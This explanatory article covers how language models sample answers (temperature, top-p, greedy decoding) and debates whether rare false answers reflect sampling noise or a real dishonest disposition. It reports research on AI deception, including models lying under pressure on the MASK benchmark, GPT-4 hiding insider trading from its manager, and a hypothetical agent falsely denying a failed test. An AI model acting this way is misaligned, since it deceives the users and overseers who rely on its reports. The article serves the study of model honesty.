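# Stochastic sampling and the meaning of an occasional lapse in language models

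## How a model's answer is drawn and what counts as a lapse

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A second, much simpler procedure then picks one piece at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is known as stochastic sampling. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini write their answers by repeating these two steps. Because each pick is random, two people who ask the same model the same question can receive different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but a model that answers a question truthfully ninety-nine times may give a false answer on the hundredth, even though it had the information for a true one.

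People disagree about what to infer from that hundredth answer. Most would agree that someone who lies in one conversation out of a hundred is a person who sometimes lies. Whether the same reasoning applies to a language model depends partly on how its answers are sampled.

### From scores to an answer

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of them. For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit, from the text so far. Logits can be any number, negative ones included, so software has to turn them into probabilities before it can sample. It does so with a formula called softmax:

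p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose.

Dividing the probability of token i by that of token j cancels the sums and leaves odds of exp((z_i − z_j)/T). The odds therefore depend only on the gap between the two logits, divided by T. At T = 1 the formula uses the logits unchanged. Below 1 the leading token's advantage grows, and above 1 the odds become more even. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a nearly identical formula gives the probability of finding a system in each of its energy states. A cold system stays close to its lowest state, while a hot one spreads over more of them. *The temperature parameter*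 (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, illustrates the effect with requests for an unconventional cat name. At T = 0.2 all three answers were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", while at T = 1.4 the answers included "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax".

For a question of truth and falsehood, suppose that a coding assistant has run a set of tests on a program, that one test has failed, and that the log of the run is in the model's input. The user asks whether any test failed. The truthful answer is "Yes". Let its logit stand 4.6 above the logit of "No", and leave all other tokens aside. At T = 1 the odds are exp(4.6), or about 99 to 1, so "No" comes up roughly once in a hundred draws. Other temperatures give other rates:

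| Temperature | Odds of "Yes" to "No" | Chance of "No" | Chance of "No" with top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,900 to 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 710 to 1 | 0.14% | 0 |
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 21 to 1 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

One input and one set of weights, the numbers that training fixed inside the network, lie behind every row. The logits are the same throughout, and yet the chance of the false answer rises about nine-hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. The ranking of the two answers stays put. However high the temperature goes, "No" never overtakes "Yes", and its share only creeps up towards one half. (With a full vocabulary, other tokens would take some of the probability at high temperatures, many of them nonsensical.)

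The last column adds top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, credit the rule to Holtzman and colleagues, who found in 2020 that always choosing the most likely words tends to produce degenerate, repetitive text. With p at 0.95 and T at 1, "Yes" has a probability of 99%, which is enough to reach p alone, so "No" is discarded and the user will never see it, however often they ask. At T = 2, "Yes" has only 90.9%, so the rule keeps "No" as well, and the chance of a false answer is the full 9.1%. That chance jumps from zero to 5% at a temperature of about 1.56.

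A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, this always yields "Yes". It would do so even if the gap were 0.1, although at T = 1 "No" would then come up in more than 47% of draws. Greedy decoding can also return a false answer when most sampled answers would be true. If "No" had a probability of 45% and the truthful answers were split between "Yes" at 30% and "Correct" at 25%, greedy decoding would always return the false "No", while 55% of sampled answers would be true.

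Most answers run to many tokens, and the model computes new probabilities for each one based on the input and everything written so far, so chance enters at many points. If each of 200 tokens had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of turning the answer towards a falsehood, about 18% of answers would contain such a turn. In practice the chances are not independent, because an early word changes the probabilities of all the later ones. A model that writes out its reasoning first has even more points where it can branch. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible answers to one input make up the model's output distribution.

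How much temperature matters for a factual question depends on the size of the gap between the right answer and its rivals. Staff at the University of New Mexico asked a small model for the origin of the Japanese name Kannon, and its account was right at low, medium and high temperature, apart from some garbled Sanskrit script in one answer at T = 1.4. A wide gap would produce that pattern. But the page shows only two answers per setting, so a falsehood that comes up once in a hundred draws would almost certainly not have appeared.

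### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. Google Cloud described responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic" in its Gemini guidance current in December 2025.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order varies because a server handles requests from many users together, in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore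 depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because parallel processors finish their work at unpredictable moments. The lab rejects this explanation, since a language model's calculations give exactly the same result when repeated on exactly the same set of requests.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, they increased the time for one workload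 from 26 seconds to 42.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they can only change the choice between tokens that are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A slight disturbance reverses their order, and the rest of the text may then differ. Such disturbances cannot close a gap of 4.6, so in the test-log example greedy decoding would return "Yes" on any server, busy or idle. A longer answer is less stable, because rounding can flip a near-tie over some harmless word early on, and the truthful answer may have a smaller lead in the text that follows. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which accuracy on the same set of tasks, run repeatedly at temperature 0, varied by double-digit percentages.

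Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation as a fault that engineers should remove. Joshi and colleagues would rather have services keep the frequencies of different answers stable instead, and they argue that a single fixed answer per question hides rare but dangerous outputs. Researchers studying occasional falsehoods can use exact repetition to replay a false answer and examine it, but they need stable frequencies to estimate how often false answers occur.

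### Who can set the temperature

Users of the leading commercial models can now rarely choose the temperature themselves. In December 2025, Google Cloud still documented a temperature range of 0 to 2 for Gemini models, with a default of 1. On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores any values users send for these settings, and it has announced that future model generations will return an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit all three settings, and some values produce an error.

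OpenAI's rule depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Practice has varied among Chinese developers. In May 2026 Moonshot AI listed temperature as unchangeable on at least one of its Kimi models and fixed that model's top-p at 0.95. In January 2026 DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* let users choose the temperature and recommended 0 for code and mathematics and 1.5 for creative writing. In the test-log example, with no top-p rule in force, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 would increase the false answer's share of draws from zero to 4.5%.

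A company that stops letting users set the temperature still has to pick a method for choosing tokens. Outsiders can ask a question many times and count the false answers, but cannot see how the count would change at another temperature. OpenAI also withholds token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Researchers who want to vary the temperature and read the logits therefore work mostly with models whose weights they can download.

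### Errors, lies and lapses

A false answer can be honest, because a lie contradicts information that the model has. If the log in the example had ended before the failed test, the model would have answered "No" because it lacked information, and the answer would have been an error.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure this distinction. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's own belief, made with the intent that the hearer accept it as true, and an inaccuracy as a belief that is itself false. Because a model's beliefs can't be observed directly, they infer them from its answers under neutral conditions. They ask about the same fact three times without any pressure and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say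 something false, such as when drafting a press statement, and they compare its answer with that belief to determine whether it lied. They don't test for intent, but tried to build it into the scenarios.

Lying and error don't rise and fall together on this measure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). Among the models for which Ren and colleagues list lying rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the fewest scenarios (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the most (63%).

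Those lies followed a change of prompt, but a lapse can occur without one. A lapse is an untruthful answer that contradicts information the model has, from a model that usually answers the same question truthfully. In the test-log example at T = 1, "No" is a lapse because the log is in the input and the other ninety-nine draws give "Yes". A model that nearly always answered "No" with the log in its input would have a habit of false reporting, which is different and probably more alarming. The definition leaves out intent because the dispute is partly about whether a randomly drawn token can carry any intent.

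The MASK procedure would miss most lapses. It classes a model whose neutral answers conflict as having no belief on the matter. Over three independent draws, a model that answers "No" 1% of the time would be classed this way about 3% of the time and would otherwise appear consistent. The automated grading also agreed with human labels on only 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases, which is good enough to distinguish a rate of 27% from one of 63% but far too imprecise to measure a rate of 1%.

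The lapse rate is the share of draws under stated conditions that are lapses. The conditions have to include the model, the exact input and the sampling settings, because the model in the test-log example has a lapse rate of 0.01% at one temperature and 9.1% at another. Some researchers instead report how often an answer flips when they change the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

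Two more terms, disposition and character trait, describe the model rather than its answers. A disposition is a lasting property that shows under certain conditions, either always or with some probability. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while dry, and a radioactive atom is disposed to decay even though it may well not do so in any given hour. Ren and colleagues use "propensity" in much the same sense, for a tendency to act in a certain way under specific conditions, and contrast it with capability. A character trait, such as honesty, is a disposition that shows across many situations and that people use to describe and predict an agent. A tendency to deny failed tests could be a disposition without being a character trait. Someone who calls a model dishonest expects it to give false answers on other subjects too, such as expense claims and medical records.

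Writers disagree about what a lapse shows about the model that produced it. Some think it shows very little, because the model scored the true answer higher and random sampling produced the false one. Others see it as a sign of a real disposition to answer falsely, which seldom shows because its probability is low. A third view is that a model can produce many characters, and sampling occasionally draws a dishonest one. Some also hold that a lapse differs in kind from a human moral slip, so the conclusions people draw about someone who has lied once do not apply to a model.

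## The view that a lapse is sampling noise

One view is that the false answer in the test-log example was just an unlucky draw. On this view, the network produced the right probabilities but the sampler picked a bad token, so the falsehood should not be attributed to the model, just as a printer's error is not attributed to the author.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, supports this view with an imaginary machine that contains no neural network. The machine completes two sentences about itself by tossing two coins. One coin determines whether it "will" or "will not" trade on insider information, and the other whether it "will" or "will not" admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the sentences describe a machine that trades and hides it, so someone who judged by outputs alone would call it deceitful at that rate. But the two tosses are independent,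 and no part of the machine responds to what the user believes or to what silence would gain. Biasing the coins toward this combination would make it more common without making the mechanism deceitful. Shkolnikov reserves the word "deceit" for an output that misrepresents information the system has, where the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective.

### Selection misattribution

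A language model is more complicated than two coins, but if rounding is left aside, chance enters it only at the draw. The text so far fixes everything before that, including the network's internal state and its scores. Suppose two runs share the same text up to and including the user's question, and one then answers "Yes" and the other "No". Until the draw the two runs were identical, so nobody can say that the model had decided to lie in one and to tell the truth in the other. (Guessing games in which a model supposedly holds a secret choice raise the same problem.)

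Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for the mistake of treating a sampled output as the model's preference when the model scored another answer higher. "Preference" here means whichever answer has the higher score. If a model that has traded on an insider tip scores a denial above an admission, its preference is potentially deceitful. If it scores the admission higher but the sampler returns the denial, the output is false but the preference is truthful. By this standard, every one-word lapse that greedy decoding would have avoided came from a model with a truthful preference.

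The criticism applies to some well-known research. In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played a trading agent that acted on an insider tip and then hid the tip from its manager. They sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.9 with a top-p of 0.95 and counted the results. They did not compare the model's scores for disclosure and concealment before sampling, so the count alone can't distinguish a preference for concealment from an unlucky draw.

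### The log-reading experiment

To show the mistake in real models, Shkolnikov used two whose scores anyone can read, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model received a twenty-line equipment log and then yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether more than four entries recorded something being taken offline. Every question had a correct answer that could be determined from the log. The questions varied in difficulty because some counts were closer than others to the number in the question. Shkolnikov recorded the scores for "Yes" and "No" before sampling any answers.

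Each model had 480 test states. The sampling rule allowed the false answer in 123 of them for Gemma and 31 for Qwen, and excluded it in the rest. In the states where it was allowed, about one draw in five was false. If that rate held for both models, roughly 5% of all Gemma's draws and a little over 1% of Qwen's were false.

In a second arm, an outside random selector chose between the fixed strings "Yes" and "No". It had no access to the log and no motive to mislead. It returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models had scored the true answer higher in most states.

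The second result was predictable, since any fair coin would have come out near one half, but it shows that readers can't tell from a transcript how its answers were picked. In 357 states, the sampler's truncation kept Gemma from ever giving a false answer, whatever probability its scores gave to one. A record with no false answers under a truncating sampler therefore doesn't show that the model's output distribution gave them no probability.

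The one-in-five figure may include ordinary counting errors, because it covers every state in which the sampler could return the false answer, including any in which the model scored that answer higher. Shkolnikov chose counting questions because looking up a single entry left no false alternative to sample. Counting is harder for these models than looking something up, so the probability on the wrong answer may reflect uncertainty that was already in the scores and that the sampler passed on. Checking a log for a failed test is a lookup, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a standard sampler to return a false "No" about one.

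### The smoothing account of the tail

The noise view does not by itself explain why the false answer has any probability at all. One explanation from research on text generation is that part of the low-probability tail is a by-product of training.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling to deal with the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens to which a model gives a small probability each at every step. Together, these tokens are sampled too often. Sampling from GPT-2 without truncation produced a news story about stranded whales that included an invented species, the "umidauda". Text sampled this way had a perplexity (a measure of how surprising each token is) of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human writing and 13.1 for text sampled with top-p at 0.95.

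Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, turned this into a simple formula:

P_model = λ P_true + (1 − λ) Q

P_true is the distribution of the text the model learned from, Q is a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The even spread arises because training penalises the model, for each word in the training text, by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. The penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 1%, 20.7 for one in a billion, and infinite for zero, so a model does better if it leaves a little probability on every word. This is harmless when the model only scores existing text, but it becomes a fault when a sampler draws words from the distribution. On this account, truncation removes Q and recovers the words that P_true allows.

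A lapse would then be a part of Q that truncation failed to remove. The formula makes this unlikely. If λ is 0.8, an example value from Hewitt and colleagues, and Q is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words, smoothing adds 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, to each word's probability. The false "No" in the test-log example has a probability of 1%, which is 2,500 times as large. P_true is also a distribution over text that people wrote, and people sometimes deny that anything went wrong, so perfect desmoothing would leave such denials in place.

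Top-p also removes the "No", but it does so because "Yes" alone uses up the 95% allowance. Hewitt and colleagues consider this a defect. After the word "Donald", one GPT-2 model gave "Trump" 96%, so top-p removed every other surname. They propose a rule that removes a word only if its probability is below a small threshold, which was never above 0.4% in their tests. This rule would keep the "No". They acknowledge that top-p may be better for answering questions, since it kept only the correct answer when they prompted for capital cities.

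Larger artefacts are possible. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) trace some of them to the network's last layer, which turns a fairly short list of numbers into scores for the whole vocabulary. This layer can't produce every pattern of probabilities, so training aims for the nearest one available, which may rank an implausible word above a plausible one. They prove that if a model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more than δ, it never overestimates any probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). To rule out an artefact of 1%, δ would have to be about 0.01, so that no true probability was underestimated by more than about 1% in relative terms. No real model is likely to be that accurate. A defender of the noise view can therefore still suggest that the "No" is such an error, though the paper's pilot experiments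 concerned open-ended writing and did not compare true answers with false ones.

*Top-nσ* (2024) describes the same tail in terms of logits. Most tokens' logits form a bell curve, as random noise typically does, and the few informative tokens lie outside it. This is partly because the network must give a finite score even to words that should be impossible. The description fits thousands of irrelevant words well, but "No" is one of the two most relevant words in reply to a yes-or-no question.

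In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the tail is noise. They ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often truncation would have excluded the token the writer used. Top-p at 0.9 would have excluded about 8% of the writers' tokens, and keeping only the ten likeliest tokens would have excluded about 18%. The share of writers' tokens excluded was close to the share of probability removed. If the tail were mostly an artefact, writers would have used its tokens much less often than their probabilities suggest. The match holds on average, and the researchers caution that it doesn't prove the models' probabilities accurate.

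In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) studied how tail noise affects answers by testing thirteen small open-weight models on school word problems and a ten-option multiple-choice exam at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Six of the models scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower on the exam at 1.3 than at 0.7. Most of the lost correct answers were replaced by text that ran to the length limit or never reached an answer, while the share of completed wrong answers stayed flat or fell. Tail noise therefore tends to look like gibberish, unlike a brief, grammatical denial that any test failed.

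At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, truncation brought no clear improvement in the models that kept their accuracy. The largest gain was 3.3 points, though the results were statistically consistent with a gain of up to 9. The test was too imprecise to rule out an effect on one answer in a hundred. It also measured accuracy on hard questions, where a wrong answer need not contradict anything the model has learned. Still, if tail noise were a common source of well-formed falsehoods at ordinary settings, removing the tail should have helped more visibly.

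Lapses on services that already truncate the sampling distribution are also hard to explain on the smoothing account, because truncation is meant to remove noise. With two candidate answers and a top-p of 0.95, for example, the false one can reach a user only if the model gives it a probability above 5%.

### Whether the top-ranked answer is what the model prefers

Without the smoothing account, the noise view depends on the claim that a model's preference is the order in which it scores the possible answers. The main argument for this claim is that the model alone determines that order. In the test-log example, adjusting the temperature changes how often "No" comes up, but not which answer ranks first.

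Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise the same worry about estimating a model's confidence from how often it repeats an answer. Any confidence a model has must be stored in its weights, so frequencies that shift with temperature and top-p give a distorted picture of it. But they also suggest that a temperature of 1 with no truncation is less arbitrary than other settings, because it is normally the setting at which the model learned its probabilities. By that reasoning, the 1% for "No" at T = 1 is as much the model's own as the ranking is. Keeling and Street still do not treat such a frequency as a degree of belief, since nobody has shown why it should track belief. A defender of the noise view can likewise object that nobody has shown why it should track willingness to lie.

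The ranking also has weaknesses. It ignores the size of the gap between probabilities, so a model at 51 to 49 and a model at 99 to 1 count as equally truthful. Shkolnikov writes of cases in which a model "strongly favors" the truth, which does depend on the size of the gap. The ranking also compares tokens, although it is statements that are true or false. As Keeling and Street point out, "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, and rewording a question can change the probabilities. When the probability of a true answer is split among synonyms, a false "No" can rank first even if the affirmative answers are more likely in total. The log-reading experiment avoided this problem by allowing only two words, but most conversations have no such restriction.

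A model may almost never produce its top-ranked answer when the answer is long. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a model whose likeliest word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. The chance of sampling the likeliest word ten times in a row is 0.45^10, or about one in 2,900, and for twenty words it is about one in 8.6 million. Picking the single likeliest output is the best policy only if one exact text counts as a success and all others as equal failures, which is a strange standard for prose. Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest word at each step, doesn't even guarantee the likeliest text, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations.

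Greedy decoding can also produce text plainly unlike a model's usual output. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue web pages, 74% of the greedy continuations got stuck in a loop, compared with 0.2% of those sampled without truncation and 0.3% of human ones. The loops are poor evidence that GPT-2 preferred to repeat itself and that sampling hid this preference. Defenders of the sampling-noise view can reply that GPT-2 was a weak model writing long passages. In a one-word answer, greedy decoding does return the most likely output, and there is no room for a loop.

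A higher probability also doesn't reliably mark the better of two answers. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared the probability of whole answers with their correctness on six benchmarks. Across different questions, answers with higher probability were often more likely to be correct. Among repeated answers to the same question, the correlation was weak, and it was negative about as often as positive. The probability of a long answer depends heavily on its wording, so this result may reveal little about a choice between "Yes" and "No". But it weakens the idea that sampling generally pulls a model away from a correct answer that it ranks first.

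Training is another reason to consider the probabilities of answers as well as their ranking. Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average score by making high-scoring answers more likely. If a true answer earns 1 and a false one 0, a model that samples the true answer 51% of the time averages 0.51 and one that samples it 99% of the time averages 0.99, although both would score 1 with greedy decoding. This training therefore acts directly on the probability of the false answer.

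On the noise view, the last 1% of lapses could be a residue that training was too weak to remove. Let q be the probability of the false answer. As the gap between the two logits widens, the average reward rises at a rate of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when q is 1%. The push towards the truth is therefore about twenty-five times weaker at 1% than at even odds, and it keeps weakening as q falls. This explanation assumes that the grader recognises the false answer. A grader that couldn't check the log and gave higher marks to reassuring reports would raise the probability of "No" while "Yes" still ranked first, and the same 1% would then be a product of training.

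The log-reading results also count against leaving the model out of the explanation. Under the same sampling rule, Gemma could give a false answer in 123 states and could not in 357, so the difference came from the scores. In the two-coin machine, by contrast, the second coin has the same odds whatever the first one shows. The sampler explains why a particular draw was false, but not why some questions produce false answers and others don't. Shkolnikov could accept this, because the paper's conclusion is narrower than the noise view. It is that a false output doesn't identify a preference for falsehood, and that even a real preference for a false answer may come from a mistake.

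### Short answers with nothing at stake

The equipment questions allowed only one word, and the models gained nothing from a wrong answer. This simple setting suited Shkolnikov's purpose, because a single counterexample is enough to refute the rule that a false output reveals a false preference, and it is clearest where no motive could be at work. But it doesn't show how many lapses are of the same kind in the settings that worry people, such as when an AI agent reports on work it has botched. The sampler has no information about the stakes, so if false answers became more probable when lying was advantageous, the cause would have to be in the scores. The scores did shift in Shkolnikov's separate tests of what the listener already knew.

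One unlucky draw could also produce a whole paragraph of confident falsehood. Suppose the sampler draws "No" and the model continues with a sentence saying that every test passed. Once "No" is part of the text, the continuation that fits it may rank first at every later step. Shkolnikov raises this possibility about the GPT-4 trading experiment, where earlier sampled acts of concealment became part of the text from which the model continued. Strictly, though, selection misattribution applies only to the token where the sampler departed from the network's ranking. The network itself scored the other tokens in the false paragraph highest, with the failed test still in its input and a correction possible at every step.

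## The view that a lapse shows a real disposition of low probability

On a rival to the noise view, a 1% chance of a false answer is itself a property of the model, and each lapse is a rare display of it. The strongest argument for this view compares two models that both score "Yes" above "No" when the log shows a failed test. The gap between the logits is 4.6 in the first model and 18.4 in the second. With plain sampling at T = 1, the first denies the failure about once in a hundred draws and the second about once in a hundred million. Over a thousand failed tests, the first would be expected to give around ten false reports and the second almost certainly none. The sampler is the same for both, so this difference can only come from the models, yet the noise view treats them as equivalent because both score the true answer higher.

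### Dispositions that show only sometimes

Philosophers' usual example of a disposition is fragility. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. This account doesn't cover things that only sometimes do what they are disposed to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Charles Sanders Peirce described such a disposition in 1910, when he compared a die to a man with a habit. He wrote that the die has a "would-be", and that its one-in-three chance of showing a three or a six describes this property. Karl Popper developed the idea from 1957 as "propensity", to make sense of the chances of single events, such as a radium atom's even chance of decaying within 1,600 years.

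Philosophers who accept propensities disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to do. The early Popper held that a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. Ronald Giere held in 1973 that it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three in any one throw. The model in the test-log example could have a strong tendency to deny the failure in about 1% of draws, or a weak tendency to deny it in each draw. Both descriptions fit the same counts, though saying that the model reliably lies once in a hundred times sounds much worse than saying it is slightly inclined to lie.

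Critics object that propensities explain nothing, just as Molière's "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain why opium makes people sleep. The objection has less force when applied to language models than to atoms, because anyone with access to the weights can compute the gap of 4.6 before the sampler draws a token.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, proposed replacing the simple account with one on which a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where those conditions hold. A case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a scenario specified in enough detail to include everything that causally affects the outcome. A crystal glass is fragile even if it would survive a fall at one lucky angle, because it would break in most other falls. A concrete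 block is not fragile if it would shatter only when it landed on one particular corner with exactly the right force.

Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, identified a problem with this proposal for anything that works by chance. Imagine an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every possible fall. However precisely someone describes the fall, it isn't true that the object would break, only that it very probably would. There are then no cases in which it would break, so the proposal implies that it is not fragile. Vetter's remedy is to let each case cover the whole course of events, including the outcome of the chance process. In the test-log example, a case would then consist of the input, the settings and the random number that the sampler used, and the model denies the failure in 1% of cases.

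For Manley and Wasserman, whether 1% is a suitable proportion depends on context. In one of their examples, a man counts as disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. Vetter shows that the figure can be much lower. If fragility means a disposition to break in any situation at all, the cases include all the time a glass sits in a cupboard, and even a fragile glass may break in fewer than 1% of them. It still counts as fragile because sturdy objects break in even fewer. Vetter sees this as a problem for the proposal, because "suitable proportion" is not very informative if it can mean anything from almost none to almost all.

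The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Repeated draws from one input avoid this problem because the output distribution provides the weights. The problem returns when someone asks how often a model lies in general, across all the questions people might ask it.

### What training fits

Training directly adjusts a language model's probabilities, whereas a glass's tendency to break is not trained. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses a logarithmic penalty, which leads the model to keep a little probability on every word. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, this is essentially the only penalty that both depends solely on the probability the model gave to the actual next word and is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true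 frequencies.

Suppose that after a certain kind of passage, writers put "No" 1% of the time and "Yes" otherwise. A model's average penalty is 0.056 if it gives "No" a probability of 1%, 0.070 if it gives 0.1%, and 0.127 if it gives 10%. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 1% from both sides, and a model that learned only which word is more likely would do worse than one that also learned how much more likely it is.

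In the paper, Adnan Aboulalaâ compares the draw to a dart thrown at a line that the model has divided into pieces, one for each word. The dart lands at random and carries no information about language, so everything the model has learned is in the lengths of the pieces. Someone who judges the model's preferences only by which piece is longest ignores most of what it learned in training.

Reinforcement learning changes the lengths again. Its simplest form follows the policy gradient:

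∇J(θ) = E[(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y for a sampled answer. π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing y given x, R is the grader's score, and b is a baseline, often the average score of several answers to the same input. J is the expected score, which training is meant to raise. ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest, and E is an average over sampled answers. The algorithm makes a sampled answer more likely if its score is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference.

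This expression does not depend on which answer ranks first. Training lowers the probability of a false "No" even though "Yes" ranks higher, but only if the model samples "No" during training. If the model samples sixteen answers to each prompt, a lapse with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of the groups. In the other 85%, every answer is "Yes", every score equals the average, and the prompt does not change the weights. This is why training pushes the model so weakly towards the truth at 1%, and why a defender of the noise view can call the last 1% a residue.

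That description doesn't fit all training. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from the distribution it started with. The optimum is then the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and the total rescaled to 1, where R is the grader's score for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the false answer, "No", started at 10%, that the grader gives 1 for the truth and 0 for the falsehood, and that β is 0.417. The odds in favour of the truth rise from 9 to 1 to about 99 to 1. The remaining 1% is part of the optimum for the developers' objective, so further training would not remove it.

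None of this shows that the model has its own purpose in lying. Pretraining fits the model to how often people write denials, which is primarily a fact about people. Shkolnikov compares the model to someone reading a misleading script aloud, where the strategy comes from the script rather than the reader. A defender of the disposition view can accept this comparison, because people pick up many of their habits from others and those habits are still their own.

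### Character traits as scores

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) formalises this way of thinking by defining traits by behaviour alone. A trait measure is any function that takes a list of inputs with the model's responses and returns a score, such as the percentage of questions the model answered truthfully. A trait is a particular score. The smaller the average squared distance between a model's scores and that score, the more consistently the model shows the trait. A character is a collection of traits.

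By this definition, being 99% truthful is a trait in its own right. Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of lapsing on each question. On samples of 100 questions, the average squared distance of its score from 99% is about 1 squared percentage point, and from 100% it is about 2. On samples of 10,000 questions, the figures are about 0.01 and 1.01. Longer tests therefore make it harder to describe the model as perfectly truthful but unlucky.

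Ward and colleagues wanted to keep a model that answers at random from counting as having a trait because of one lucky sample, and their definition does this. But under that definition, a model that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would consistently show the trait of being 50% truthful, because it would score close to 50% on any long test. A small squared distance therefore shows that a rate is stable, but not that the rate comes from how the model handles the questions.

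In one experiment, they asked each model 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people and repeated the sampling 100 times. GPT-4 was the least hostile and had the narrowest spread of scores, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more hostile and less consistent. Other experiments tested intentions. They defined a model as intending an outcome if it changes its answer when the outcome will happen anyway. For example, a model that tells a heart-attack patient to call an ambulance intends the ambulance to come if it recommends something else, such as aspirin, once an ambulance is on its way. The largest models tested scored almost perfectly for helpful and harmless intentions, and no model consistently intended unethical means to a goal.

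In the tests of belief and intention, Ward and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and kept one fixed response per question. The spread in those scores comes from the choice of questions, so a lapse could not have appeared. In the test of attitudes, random sampling and the choice of questions both contributed to the spread.

They also examined whether traits persist through a conversation. When they placed ten question-and-answer pairs before the new questions, GPT-4's average truthfulness hardly depended on how truthful those pairs were, but its scores varied more after untruthful ones. After longer runs of untruthful answers, GPT-4 began to mirror them, but the other models did not. A lapse rate measured in fresh conversations may therefore not hold in conversations that already contain falsehoods.

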